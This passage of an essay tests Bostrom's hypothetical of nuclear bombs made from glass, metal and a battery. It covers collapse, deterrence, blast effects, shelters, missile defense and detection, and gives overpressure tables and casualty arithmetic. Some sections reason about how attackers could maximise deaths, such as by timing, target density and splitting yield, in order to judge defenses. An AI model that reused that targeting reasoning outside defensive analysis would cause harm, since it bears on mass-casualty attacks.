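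Whether world output would fall by half is less certain. Cities held 20 percent of the world's people in 1950, so they would have produced half of world output only if the average city dweller produced four times as much as the average person elsewhere. That is possible, since the richest countries were also the most urban, but the people who fled would still produce something. Output would therefore probably fall by half only if the collapse spread to the towns, which depended on the cities for machinery, fuel, credit and customers. The towns' lost output could easily make up the difference.

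The same scenario would be worse today. According to the United Nations, 45 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 3.7 billion, lived in cities in 2025. In 1950 most people lived close to where their food grew, and a much smaller share do now.

### The two endings

In the ending Bostrom calls optimistic, governments stay in control. Fallout has made many places uninhabitable, people have abandoned the cities, and nobody uses electricity or glass. The authorities may execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. They pay informants, raid homes and monitor everyone.

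Bostrom includes "continuous digital monitoring", which does not fit a world without electricity. The authorities could keep some electricity for themselves, since he allows for a few guarded military depots, but somebody would then have to watch the people in the depots. A government of the late 1940s would also have had no digital monitoring.

Orwell considered the same possibility in 1945 and expected almost the reverse. He proposed as a general rule that expensive weapons favor despotism, while cheap ones give ordinary people a chance, as the musket did in the American and French revolutions. He thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world into barbarism, but might instead have ended national sovereignty and the centralized police state.

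Orwell's hopeful alternative depends on a comparison with muskets that does not really hold. One person with a musket can't do much, so a revolution needs thousands of people who agree. An easy bomb would let one person destroy a city whatever everyone else wanted, so it would help tiny minorities at least as much as the common people. But Orwell's argument also reveals a weakness in Bostrom's optimistic ending. The government might not last, because its police would have to raid and execute people who could destroy a police headquarters, and every harsh raid would give somebody a new reason to do it.

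In Bostrom's pessimistic ending, law and order break down. Societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and disease follow. The disintegration stops only when nobody can put together a bomb and a delay detonator from stored materials or scrap. The delay gives an attacker time to escape, but someone willing to die could do without it, so the collapse might have to go further than Bostrom supposes.

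The two endings may also follow one another. If the police order failed, the breakdown would follow, and a local warlord who restored order would have strong reason to ban glass and batteries again.

### Why recovery would bring the danger back

Collapse would not solve the problem permanently. Bostrom points out that survivors would remember how the cities were destroyed and pass the knowledge on. The bomb would become possible again once people relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. If they forgot the method, they would rediscover it when they returned to nuclear physics.

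This would limit recovery to a low level of technology. Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1800, and people had made glass and metal for thousands of years before that. A society that wanted to be safe would have to stay at roughly the level of technology Europe had before Volta. The world then had about one billion people, compared with 2.5 billion in 1950. A recovering world could perhaps feed more than a billion, because better crop rotation and knowledge of hygiene don't require electricity, but it could hardly support modern industry.

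The ceiling would also keep a recovering society from developing a defense. Inventing a technology that protected cities from the explosions, if that is possible at all, would presumably require laboratories, factories and electric power, and these would make the bomb possible again.

Descendants of those who survived the destruction might regard batteries with horror, and a strong taboo against them could slow the return of the bomb. But the taboo would have to hold in every community for centuries, even though batteries would be useful to anybody who broke it, and it would do least to restrain the few people who wanted destruction.

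### Whether states would have deterred one another

The strongest doubt about this history concerns the wars. States might have been too afraid of retaliation to use the bomb at all.

Poison gas is a good precedent. Germany and Britain held large stocks of it throughout the Second World War, but neither used it against the other's troops or cities. Italy did use gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, where the victims could not retaliate with gas. Orwell expected the great powers to treat the atomic bomb the same way, tacitly agreeing never to use it on each other and threatening those who could not retaliate, but everyone could retaliate if the bomb were easy to make.

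The easy bomb would also remove one cause of instability in the early Cold War. Bostrom writes that before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned toward striking first in a crisis, because a surprise attack might have destroyed the Soviet arsenal. If bombs could be made from windows and batteries, no attack could destroy an enemy's ability to make them, so striking first would have little advantage over waiting.

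This is a better case for deterrence than Bostrom's story allows, but deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. In the easy nukes world, a truck bomb in Moscow could come from Washington, a Ukrainian nationalist or a dismissed clerk, whereas any nuclear explosion in the real world has few suspects. A government could attack secretly and hope that someone else would be blamed, and a private attacker could start a war between two states that had no part in the attack.

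The number of possible conflicts would rise as well. The 51 founding members of the United Nations form 1,275 pairs. Most of these pairs had no quarrel, but if only 50 were hostile and each had a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in a given year, the chance of at least one war would be about 39 percent a year. In *What if every country in the world had a nuclear bomb*, published by Vice, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis accepts that more nuclear weapons would probably reduce war, but he calls deterrence a "Faustian bargain" that keeps people safe for an unknown time and then kills them.

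We can't tell from the real Cold War how reliable deterrence is. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war, but notes that scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. We have only one history to look at, as the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud says on the podcast Clearer Thinking, and it is compatible with both views.

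Even perfect deterrence between states would remove only the wars from the story and leave the individuals.

### Whether early disasters would have produced order sooner

Perhaps the first few explosions would have frightened people into cooperating before hundreds more followed. H. G. Wells imagined this in a novel before the First World War. As the University of Illinois Library's *H. G. Wells. The World Set Free* describes it, nations give way to a world government rather than risk further use of atomic bombs in war.

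Governments can act quickly at home. Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, and by the end of the month it had registered about 40 million people for identity cards. In 1945 many states still had wartime systems of registration, rationing and censorship, so they would have been better prepared than governments in the early 1930s. Bostrom expects strong public support for drastic measures once a few great cities have been destroyed.

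He is more doubtful about cooperation between states. The superpowers lived with the fear of annihilation for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. He considers the reply that the risk was not high enough to force agreement, and calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

The early postwar record seems to support him. Most of the Manhattan Project scientists favored international control of atomic energy, and in June 1946 the United States proposed it to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan. By the end of the year, Soviet opposition had left the plan deadlocked.

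But the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence than it looks. It would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. If bombs had been easy to make, there would have been no monopoly to protect, and lone attackers would have threatened Moscow and Washington alike. Once both governments had lost cities to private citizens, they would have had a common enemy. Order would probably have come sooner than it did in the Cold War, at least between the large powers.

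An agreement might still come too late. At the slower pace of 50 explosions a year, attackers would destroy about 25 city centers during six months of negotiation. If all 2,500 attackers struck within the first year, they would destroy about 1,250 in that time. Even after agreeing, governments would have to find people who needed only household materials to build a bomb.

### Milder versions of the bomb

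The history would change a good deal if the bomb were somewhat harder to make. If it required natural uranium but no enrichment, almost any government could build one, but few individuals could, because uranium is not a common household material.

An obvious response would be to control the ore, as the United States and Britain tried to do in 1944 when they set up a joint trust to buy up uranium, above all from the Belgian Congo. They could not keep it from the Soviet Union, which mined ore in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Controlling mines would therefore delay determined states without stopping them, though it might work quite well against private people.

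The world would probably have dozens of nuclear powers, fewer wars than in real history, and occasional nuclear explosions in the wars that still happened. Civil wars would be especially dangerous, because a losing faction might seize a bomb. The great powers would have a strong reason to police weaker countries, and the European empires might have used the danger as an excuse to keep their colonies. This would be a harsher world than ours, but most cities would survive.

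If this hypothetical world had one nuclear war every five years, with 20 explosions each time and 100,000 deaths per bomb, an average of 400,000 people would die each year. At that rate, the toll would take more than 900 years to reach 375 million. Civilization would be in danger only if a local war drew in powers with large arsenals. That danger already exists in the real world, where the two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads between them at the peak in 1986. Bostrom classes it with dangers from harmful incentives.

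If organized groups could also build the bomb, the outcome would depend on what those groups want. Many rebels need supporters, and destroying a city would alienate them. A group's members could also inform the police. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda show that some groups lack such restraint, but a handful of groups with a few small bombs could not destroy hundreds of cities.

People might not leave the cities. German bombing killed about 20,000 Londoners between September 1940 and May 1941, and the city kept working. If a small nuclear bomb went off somewhere in the world every few years, any one city resident would face a lower risk than Londoners did during the Blitz. The greater worry is that the bomb would not stay moderately difficult to build. If five people needed a year to build one in 1950, better tools and published experience might allow one person to do it in a month by 1980. The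 milder history would then turn into the one Bostrom describes, though people would have had thirty more years to prepare.

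## Checking whether shelters could protect against the explosions

A government that could not find the bombers could still try to limit the deaths from their bombs. In Bostrom's terms, this would close the vulnerability if it were "reasonably affordable" and kept the damage acceptable. Shelters are the obvious candidate, because several countries have built them and engineers tested some designs against real nuclear explosions in the 1950s.

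### What a nuclear explosion does

The standard reference is *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977) by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, which draws on the American tests of the 1950s and early 1960s. Most of the physical figures below come from the book or follow from its scaling rules.

The explosion begins with a fireball. The bomb's material turns into gas at tens of millions of degrees, and the air around it absorbs the energy and glows. When a one-megaton bomb explodes in the air, the fireball reaches about 130 meters across in less than a thousandth of a second and about 1.7 kilometers in ten seconds.

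The fireball's heat travels at the speed of light, so people feel it as soon as they see the flash. About a third of the energy of an air burst leaves as heat and light. On a clear day, a one-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns about 8 kilometers away and start fires over a similar area.

The bomb also emits gamma rays and neutrons immediately, and nearly all of this initial radiation arrives within a minute. Air absorbs it, and SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* gives its effective limit as several kilometers. This radiation matters most with small bombs. At 15 kilotons, a lethal dose reaches about as far as the pressure that flattens houses, but at one megaton, the blast kills people well beyond the reach of the radiation.

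The blast wave is a front of compressed air that moves faster than sound. It travels the first kilometer from a 15-kiloton explosion in roughly two seconds. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the air pressure above the normal 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). An overpressure of 5 psi puts more than 700 pounds of force on every square foot of a wall, and a wind of about 160 miles per hour follows.

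Fallout comes last. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporizes soil, which rises with the radioactive remains of the bomb. The mixture falls as dust over the next hours, mostly downwind. The Castle Bravo test contaminated more than 7,000 square miles. The radiation fades quickly at first. For every sevenfold increase in time after the explosion, the dose rate drops about tenfold, so it falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and a thousandth after two weeks.

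The distances in this table are approximate and apply to explosions at ground level.

| Overpressure | What it destroys | 15 kilotons | 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 psi | Nearly everything except very strong buried structures | 300 m | 1.1 km |
| 15 psi | Nearly all ordinary buildings, including many of concrete | 600 m | 2.5 km |
| 5 psi | Most houses and ordinary brick buildings | 1,050 m | 4.3 km |
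| 2 psi | Roofs, doors and light walls | 1,850 m | 7.6 km |
| 1 psi | Windows, with many injuries from flying glass | 2,950 m | 12 km |

The two columns are related by the cube-root rule. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so the distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield. For example, eight times the yield doubles the distance. One megaton is about 67 times 15 kilotons, and the cube root of 67 is about four, so each distance in the last column is about four times the 15-kiloton distance beside it.

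The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. A bomb with eight times the yield destroys four times the area, while eight small bombs set far enough apart destroy eight times the area. Many attackers with small bombs can therefore do more damage than one attacker with the same total yield.

### Explosions on the ground

The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 580 meters above the city. At that height, the blast reflects off the ground, and the reflected wave merges with the direct one and strengthens it. At the best height, a 15-kiloton explosion produces 5 psi out to about 1.7 kilometers, compared with 1.05 kilometers for a ground burst, so it wrecks more than twice the area. A private attacker with a truck would be limited to a ground burst and its smaller area of destruction. But a ground burst also digs a crater, about 80 meters across for 15 kilotons, and produces heavy local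 fallout, which an air burst largely avoids.

A common rule of thumb estimates deaths by counting everyone inside the 5 psi circle, on the assumption that survivors inside roughly balance deaths outside. By this rule, a 15-kiloton ground burst would kill nearly 40,000 people at the average density of the old County of London. The main case assumed 100,000 deaths per bomb, which now looks high unless the bomb explodes in a very crowded district or fire and fallout kill many more people. At 40,000 deaths each, 2,500 explosions would kill 100 million people, or 4 percent of humanity in 1950. Attackers would need larger bombs or more of them to reach Bostrom's death threshold, but they could still reach the economic threshold.

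### How near a shelter can be

A strong shelter far enough from a nuclear explosion can save people who would die in an ordinary building at the same spot. But every shelter fails if it is too close. Nobody in the crater survives, and hardly any structure close to it does.

Suppose a city has 10,000 people per square kilometer, spread evenly, and all of them are in shelters when a bomb explodes. If each shelter saves everyone inside up to its design pressure and nobody above it, the number of deaths depends on the area in which shelters fail.

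| Protection | Deaths, 15 kilotons | Deaths, 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings (5 psi) | 35,000 | 580,000 |
| Shelters built for 15 psi | 11,000 | 200,000 |
| Shelters built for 100 psi | 3,000 | 40,000 |

Even the weaker shelters would save about two thirds of the people who would otherwise die, and the stronger ones would save more than nine tenths. Engineers have good reason to think this is achievable. In *Civil Defense Shelters*, Chester and Zimmerman (1986) reviewed more than a thousand documents at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and concluded that the technology was mature. Some simple covered trenches had withstood more than 50 psi in tests with conventional explosives. When a shelter has a flexible roof and the right kind of soil on top, the soil forms an arch that carries part of the load.

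They also report that by the early 1960s planners had stopped trying to protect civilians from very close explosions because it cost too much. In a 1969 study, the plan that saved the most lives on a limited budget left the most crowded districts undefended and spent the money where fewer people lived. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would target those crowded districts.

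### Nagasaki, Switzerland and the American studies

Nagasaki had dug tunnel shelters into its hillsides before the bombing, but few residents went to them that morning because no attack had followed earlier alarms. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) cites an American medical study's estimate that only about 2,000 people were in underground shelters, in a city of more than 200,000. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1946 that a few hundred people who were well placed inside the tunnels survived, even near ground zero. According to HistoryNet, the Survey also considered Japan's deep tunnels able to survive nuclear weapons unless attacked directly.

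The museum, however, states that some tunnels very close to ground zero could not have protected anyone. Both accounts may be right, since someone deep in a tunnel was much safer than someone near its mouth. The bomb exploded about 500 meters above the ground, so even the nearest tunnel was about half a kilometer away. Nagasaki therefore doesn't show what happens when a bomb explodes on the ground beside a tunnel's entrance.

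An underground torpedo factory in the city withstood lower pressure. It was about a mile from ground zero, according to Stars and Stripes' *Nagasaki tunnel arms factory became a refuge for victims*, and the overpressure there was well below 15 psi. The travel site Dark Tourism's *Sumiyoshi WWII tunnels* reports that some 1,800 people worked in the factory and that its interior survived largely intact.

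Switzerland has tried to protect its whole population. Swiss Federalism's *New brochure on population shelters* reports about nine million places in some 370,000 shelters, which is more than one place per inhabitant. No other country matches this coverage. Swissinfo reports that in 2006 Switzerland had places for 114 percent of its population, Sweden for about 81 percent and Finland for about 70 percent.

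A typical Swiss shelter is a reinforced concrete cellar with blast-resistant covers, an emergency exit, and air valves and filters. Swiss Shelters' *Swiss civil protection shelter programme* gives the design pressure as 1 bar (about 14.5 psi), so the shelter should hold beyond roughly 600 meters from a 15-kiloton ground burst. Occupants need supplies for at least two weeks, according to The Local's *Strong interest in shelters* (2023). That is a sensible period for waiting out the fallout from one attack.

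Homeowners who do not build a required shelter place may have to pay a levy of 1,400 Swiss francs, a rate Swissinfo describes as a recent increase. If a place costs about as much to build as the levy, nine million places would cost 12.6 billion francs, though the real cost may be higher or lower. Shelters also cost money to maintain. Swissinfo reports a proposal to give up the roughly 100,000 private shelters with fewer than seven places, because their ventilation units are over forty years old and expensive to refit.

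In the United States, the leading advocate of shelters was the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had gone with Szilard to see Einstein in 1939. He led Project Harbor, a six-week study in the summer of 1963. In *Civil Defense*, Wigner (1998) recalls that about 60 scientists and engineers took part and wrote more than 600 pages. Wigner then helped start a civil defense project at Oak Ridge, which the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission jointly funded. Early on, the project studied whether blast shelters in cities were feasible, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory annual report.

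One Oak Ridge idea was to connect a city's shelters with tunnels, so that people could enter at the nearest point and walk underground to less crowded shelters. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Survey of Underground Tunnel Practice* lists the engineering studies of 1965, which included a design for part of Detroit. Researchers later looked for tunnels that could also serve the city in peacetime. However, Chester and Zimmerman describe a 1970 analysis of Detroit in which connected shelters cost more than separate ones, because people were expected to walk away from the dense districts and leave some of the space there empty.

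Wigner's group still considered civil defense technically feasible in 1967, and the Oak Ridge review doesn't contradict that. Politics stopped the American programs. President Truman's administration proposed a network of public shelters after 1950, but Congress refused to fund it once the Korean War had settled into a stalemate, as Atomic Skies' *rock to hide me* (2013) recounts. In 1986 Chester and Zimmerman thought a program costing over $100 billion was very unlikely, since most politicians considered a nuclear war improbable. In the easy nukes world, explosions would happen regularly, so voters would probably pay for shelters.

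### No time to reach the shelter

All of these programs assume that people have time to get inside. The engineering firm Bechtel designed shelters for Providence, Rhode Island, in 1967 so that every resident could walk to one within 30 minutes. This was a reasonable goal when the danger was a Soviet missile, which radar could detect during its flight of about half an hour.

Other plans need even more time. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, the Swiss authorities allow people five days to clear out their shelters, many of which normally serve as storerooms, hobby rooms or archives. The covered trenches that did well in tests take 24 to 48 hours to dig.

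A bomb in a parked truck gives no warning. By the time anyone sees the flash, the heat and much of the initial radiation have already arrived, and people a kilometer away have about two seconds before the blast. They can drop to the floor, which helps a little, but they don't have time to reach the cellar. People farther away have time to move away from the windows. Someone 12 kilometers from a one-megaton explosion would have about half a minute.

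The shelters can only work as the second table supposes if people live in them all the time. If everyone just slept there for eight hours a night, they would be protected for a third of the day. But an attacker can choose the hour and would naturally choose noon on a weekday, when the shelters would save hardly anyone from the blast.

Some attackers, however, might announce a bomb to extort money, and after one explosion people in other cities might stay under cover for a few days in case more followed. But at 50 explosions a year, one would occur somewhere in the world about every week, so the period of alarm would never end.

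Fallout is a more important exception. Except close to the explosion, it takes several minutes to hours to arrive, so people downwind have time to reach a basement. They need heavy material around them, and the American government used to recommend two to three feet of concrete or earth, according to ORAU's *The history of fallout shelters in the United States*. Such shelters are cheap. Chester and Zimmerman put the cost at about $50 per person sheltered in new masonry buildings, in the dollars of the time. The easy nukes world would have good reason to build them, because they could prevent many deaths in the suburbs and the countryside. They would not protect people near the bomb, as Vicars pointed out when the Kennedy administration was promoting fallout shelters.

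### Buildings, industry and the next attack

Even a perfect shelter protects only the people inside it. Suppose every resident of a city is safely underground when a 15-kiloton bomb explodes at street level in the city center. The bomb still wrecks most ordinary buildings within about a kilometer, along with the machines, water mains and power lines there.

Cold War planners knew they would lose buildings, but they expected the attack to end. The Department of Defense (1963) wanted civil defense to limit the damage of a large attack and to prepare for the earliest possible recovery. Two weeks of food makes sense if the attack will end. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* warned that conditions would keep getting worse for some time even after such a war ended. In the easy nukes world, the attacks would never end, because the bombers belong to no army that could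 surrender.

A second explosion might come while people were still waiting for the fallout from the first to fade. They would then have to stay inside longer than two weeks, with supplies running out and air valves perhaps damaged. This would not happen often if explosions were rare in any one city, but nobody could know in advance when it was safe to come out.

### The cost of a shelter and the cost of a bomb

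Defense analysts in the 1960s used a cost exchange ratio, which compared the cost of a shelter program with what an enemy would have to spend on additional weapons to cancel its benefit. A Soviet missile and its warhead cost millions of dollars, so the ratio could favor the defender.

We can do the same calculation for a city of one million people. Chester and Zimmerman give $500 to $2,500 as the usual cost of a place in a small blast shelter, with $1,000 as a representative figure. Prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s, so a place would cost about $3,000 today, and sheltering the whole city would cost about $3 billion. If the parts for an easy bomb cost $100, a second bomb would cost one thirty-millionth as much as the shelters.

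If everyone is in a 15 psi shelter, the first 15-kiloton bomb kills about 11,000 people instead of 35,000. Two more bombs in other parts of the city, costing another $200, bring the total back to about 33,000 and nearly cancel the benefit of $3 billion in shelters. If the shelters were built for 100 psi, the attackers would need about twelve bombs in all, which would still cost only $1,200. Estimates for shelters of that strength in Detroit ranged from $600 to $2,000 per place in 1985 dollars, or up to $6 billion for a city of a million at today's prices.

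These ratios prove less than they seem to, because attacks in this scenario are limited by the number of willing people rather than by money. If each attacker manages only one bomb, two more bombs require two more attackers, and a city of a million has on average only one attacker in a lifetime. Someone who can make a bomb in an afternoon could make three, but each additional trip into the city gives the police another chance to catch him.

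The defender also does not need to match the attacker's spending. If the shelters save 24,000 people in one explosion, they cost $125,000 per life saved. Rich countries routinely spend more than that to save a life through road safety and medicine. Shelter places for all 3.7 billion people now living in cities would cost about $11 trillion, roughly a tenth of one year's world output. That would be a heavy burden for poor countries, but it is possible over a decade or two.

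So shelters are affordable, but they fail the other half of Bostrom's condition, that the damage must become acceptable. Unless people are inside when the bomb explodes, the $3 billion buys almost no protection from the blast, and the city above is destroyed either way. Chester and Zimmerman suggest that shelters could work well alongside a missile defense that stops over 90 percent of the attack, but a bomb in a truck would need a different kind of interception.

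### Living underground

The remaining possibility is to move the whole city into the shelter. People would then need no warning, and the shelter would protect their workshops and offices too.

Experiments with shelter life are discouraging, though they were not meant to test permanent living. Between 1962 and 1967, the University of Georgia paid 3,510 volunteers to stay in shelters for anywhere from a weekend to two weeks. About 10 percent left early, and in one group of thirty children, 40 percent did. When the researchers asked how much longer people could stand to stay, the median answers ranged from two to seven days. In a Navy shelter in Maryland in August 1962, a hundred men sweated so much that their bunks never dried. The investigators thought it highly improbable that the men could have endured a second week at the same temperature.

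People in real danger would be more patient than paid volunteers were, and a permanent underground town would be far more comfortable than these shelters, which gave each person between 6 and 12 square feet. But the town would also need much more space per person. If a shelter place of 10 square feet costs $3,000 at today's prices, a square foot costs $300. If each person needs 600 square feet for a share of the homes, workplaces, schools, hospitals and passages, the town would cost $180,000 per person, or $180 billion for a city of a million. Housing everyone who now lives in a city would cost about $670 trillion, nearly six years of the world's output.

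The estimate is crude, since larger shelters cost less per square foot, but it may well be too low. Chester and Zimmerman remark that building mass transit systems in cities such as Washington, Atlanta and Miami had shown that earlier assumptions about how easy it is to build under cities were very optimistic. The figure also leaves out much of what a city depends on. Farms need sunlight, and power stations, ports and railways would mostly have to stay on the surface, where anyone could attack them.

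A worse problem for a sealed city is that attackers would live in it too. If one person in a million is willing to attack, a city of a million has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such person over a lifetime. Attackers would have the materials, because an underground city needs electricity and metal. A bomb set off inside would kill residents despite the concrete, and the tunnels would carry the blast to their neighbors.

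Dividing the population among separate bunkers could limit the loss of life. Suppose each bunker holds 1,000 people, withstands 100 psi and stands 600 meters from the next. A 15-kiloton bomb would destroy only one bunker, whether it exploded inside or outside. Even 2,500 explosions would kill only 2.5 million people, or 0.1 percent of humanity in 1950. This is the best that shelters can do to save lives.

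Spacing out bunkers works only while people stay in their own. Whenever several thousand people gather in a factory, a market or a university, they are a target again. The spacing also depends on the yield. With one-megaton bombs, the bunkers would have to be more than two kilometers apart, which leaves about 200 people per square kilometer, closer to the density of farmland than of a city. At that spacing, distance provides much of the protection that the concrete was meant to provide, and spreading people out without building bunkers would be far cheaper.

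People might also refuse to move into shelters. In the main case for 1950, with 50 ground bursts a year and 35,000 deaths in each, a person in a town or city would have about one chance in 400 of dying in an explosion each year. Londoners faced about the same risk over the eight months of the Blitz, and most of them continued to work above ground during the day. Many people would probably rather do the same, or move to a village, than bring up their children in a bunker.

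## Checking whether the bombs could be detected or intercepted

Shelters limit the damage after a bomb explodes, but a government would rather stop the bomb first, by shooting it down on its way to a city or finding it on the ground. Missile and air defenses only work against weapons that fly, so they can't stop a bomb that someone assembles in a rented room. They do show how well interception works when the defender can see the weapon coming.

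### The flying bombs of 1944

In the summer of 1944, Germany began firing the V-1 at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that carried about a ton of explosive. Time's *The Score for Robots* reports the figures that Duncan Sandys, who was in charge of the British defenses, gave to the press. The Germans launched 8,000 V-1s in 80 days, and 2,300 got through. The bombs killed 5,817 people, or two or three for each one that got through.

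The defenses improved quickly. Toward the end, fighter pilots, gunners and barrage balloons brought down about three quarters of the bombs. On their best day, 28 August, they stopped 97 of the 101 that approached England, and the other four reached London.

This was a great success against ordinary explosives. But if those four had been 15-kiloton nuclear bombs exploding at ground level in separate districts, they would have killed about 140,000 people, 24 times the toll of the whole 80 days. This assumes 35,000 deaths per bomb, the earlier estimate for ordinary buildings.

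### The scientists' claim that there is no defense

Many people in 1945 expected a countermeasure to the atomic bomb to appear, because one always had for earlier weapons. President Truman told Congress that every new weapon eventually brings some defense against it. A statement circulated in the House Naval Affairs Committee even claimed that electronic devices could already explode atomic bombs far short of their targets. Scientists promptly denied this, and the people who made the claim withdrew it.

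The best-known statement of the opposite view is *One World or None*, a collection by Compton, Arnold and colleagues (1946) that explained the atomic bomb to the public. According to Time's review, *World War III Preview*, the radar expert Louis Ridenour argued in his chapter, "There Is No Defense", that a good proportion of the bombs would get through even the most elaborate precautions, and that a few would be enough. None of the other contributors believed in an effective defense against bombs carried by aircraft or rockets either.

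Ridenour's argument depends less on the technology of 1946 than it might seem, because he only needed to show that interception is imperfect and that a single failure would destroy a large part of a city. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) credited him with predicting cruise missiles.

The strategist Bernard Brodie accepted the scientists' view, but in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) he argued that a country should protect itself by making sure it could retaliate, so that nobody would gain by attacking it. He called the objection that a victim might not know its attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", because there were only two or three powers of the first rank. But with easy nukes, a government often could not tell who had attacked it.

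### What missile defense costs today

The United States has tried twice to build a national shield against nuclear missiles with weapons in space. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, and the government spent about $30 billion on it over the next ten years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the program never came close to its goals, and that technical problems and high costs held back the weapons planned for orbit.

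President Trump ordered the current program, Golden Dome, in January 2025. His order called for a defense against missile attacks of every kind, from major powers as well as smaller ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with roughly those capabilities would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

More than 60 percent of that, or $743 billion, would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. According to TWZ, these could engage only ten missiles at once. An interceptor has to reach a missile within the three to five minutes while its engines are still burning, so it must already be nearby. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, and most of them are too far away at any moment. They also fall out of orbit after about five years, so maintaining 7,800 for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 interceptors.

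Dividing $743 billion by ten gives about $74 billion for each missile the space layer could engage at once. At the $3,000 per place estimated earlier, that would buy blast shelter places for nearly 25 million people. Leaving out the space layer would cut the total to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026), but the system could then no longer hit missiles soon after launch.

The Pentagon's own estimate is much lower. In March 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. At a Senate hearing on 29 September, David Mosher of the budget office said the office's estimate was not for the Pentagon's system and that the actual cost could be higher or lower, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had refused to brief the office on its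 plans.

Guetlein has since described a more modest goal than the one in the president's order. The first stage, due by 2028, gives priority to defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Even the more expensive system that the budget office priced could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Eighty years after Ridenour's chapter, the United States may be able to stop a small number of missiles, but his claim still holds for a large attack.

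The defender is at a cost disadvantage here, as with shelters. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein told senators firing interceptors worth millions of dollars at cheaper weapons can't work over the long term. An easy bomb with $100 worth of parts would be an extreme case of this mismatch, if it came by air at all.

Air defense could save lives in the easy nukes world by preventing private attackers from delivering bombs by air. A 15-kiloton bomb destroys a larger area if it explodes in the air than on the ground, so in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometer it would kill about 90,000 people instead of 35,000. Perfect air defenses would not reduce the number of explosions, since attackers could use trucks instead, but they would prevent more than half of the deaths from each attack that would otherwise have come by air.

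### Oppenheimer's screwdriver

Scientists in 1946 also considered bombs that would not arrive by air. At a closed congressional hearing that spring, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was asked whether three or four men could smuggle parts of an atomic bomb into New York and blow up the city. He replied that of course they could. When a senator asked how anyone could detect such a bomb in a crate or a suitcase, Oppenheimer answered, "With a screwdriver." Bird and Sherwin (2001) report the exchange in *A Fair Foreign Policy Is the Best Defense*.

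The joke meant that an inspector would have to open every crate. A few years later, Oppenheimer persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to order a secret study of the problem. The physicists Robert Hofstadter and Wolfgang Panofsky wrote the study, which became known as the Screwdriver Report. It was still classified in 2001, so little is publicly known about its conclusions. Bird and Sherwin say that American leaders realized at the time that they had no defense against a smuggled bomb and chose to play down the possibility. Their account covers what officials believed, but not what the physicists measured or how far away they thought a detector could work.

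Edward Condon, another physicist, wrote about sabotage in his chapter of *One World or None*, "The New Technique of Private War". Despite the title, his saboteurs work for a foreign government that hides bombs across the United States before a war. He warned that a shopkeeper's counter could conceal a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, and that protecting any target would require clearing the area for at least a mile around it. He thought the country would have to become a police state tighter than any in history to guard against this.

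Brodie was less worried about hidden bombs. He thought planting them would have little appeal to an aggressor, except in port cities that foreign ships could easily reach. That may be right for a state, which has other ways to deliver a bomb and a lot to lose if the plot is discovered. His argument is much less reassuring about a private attacker who already lives in the city and lacks a state's other ways to deliver a bomb.

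We can estimate how much work Condon's precautions would take. At the average density of the old County of London, a circle with a one-mile radius (3.1 square miles) would contain about 90,000 people in perhaps 30,000 homes. If an inspector can search ten homes a day, searching every home daily would take 3,000 inspectors for one target. Searching the whole county would take about 110,000, or one for every thirty residents, not counting those needed to search offices, warehouses and cars.

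Those inspectors might find real nuclear weapons, but Bostrom's "very easy" bomb takes only an afternoon to make. An inspector who visited a home in the morning would see only a window, some metal and a battery, and the home could contain a bomb by evening.

### What radiation detectors look for

Inspectors can use existing radiation detectors to search a crate without opening it. Uranium and plutonium atoms are unstable and give off radiation as they decay, mainly gamma rays and, for plutonium, many neutrons. A detector counts the radiation near an object and compares the count with the natural background. The signal weakens with distance, so customs services put detectors at gates where trucks and containers pass close by. Officers check anything that sets off an alarm, and it usually turns out to be harmless.

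Radiation detectors can find a real nuclear weapon by its fissile material, but the easy bomb contains none. Its ordinary glass, common metals and batteries give off hardly any radiation beyond the background, so until it exploded it would pass a detector as easily as a flashlight does.

Customs officers also use X-ray and gamma-ray machines that show the shapes inside a container. These are more promising because Bostrom says the parts have to be in a particular configuration, which a machine could in principle detect, as airport scanners detect the shape of a gun. But many harmless objects, including cars and phones, also combine glass, metal and electric current.

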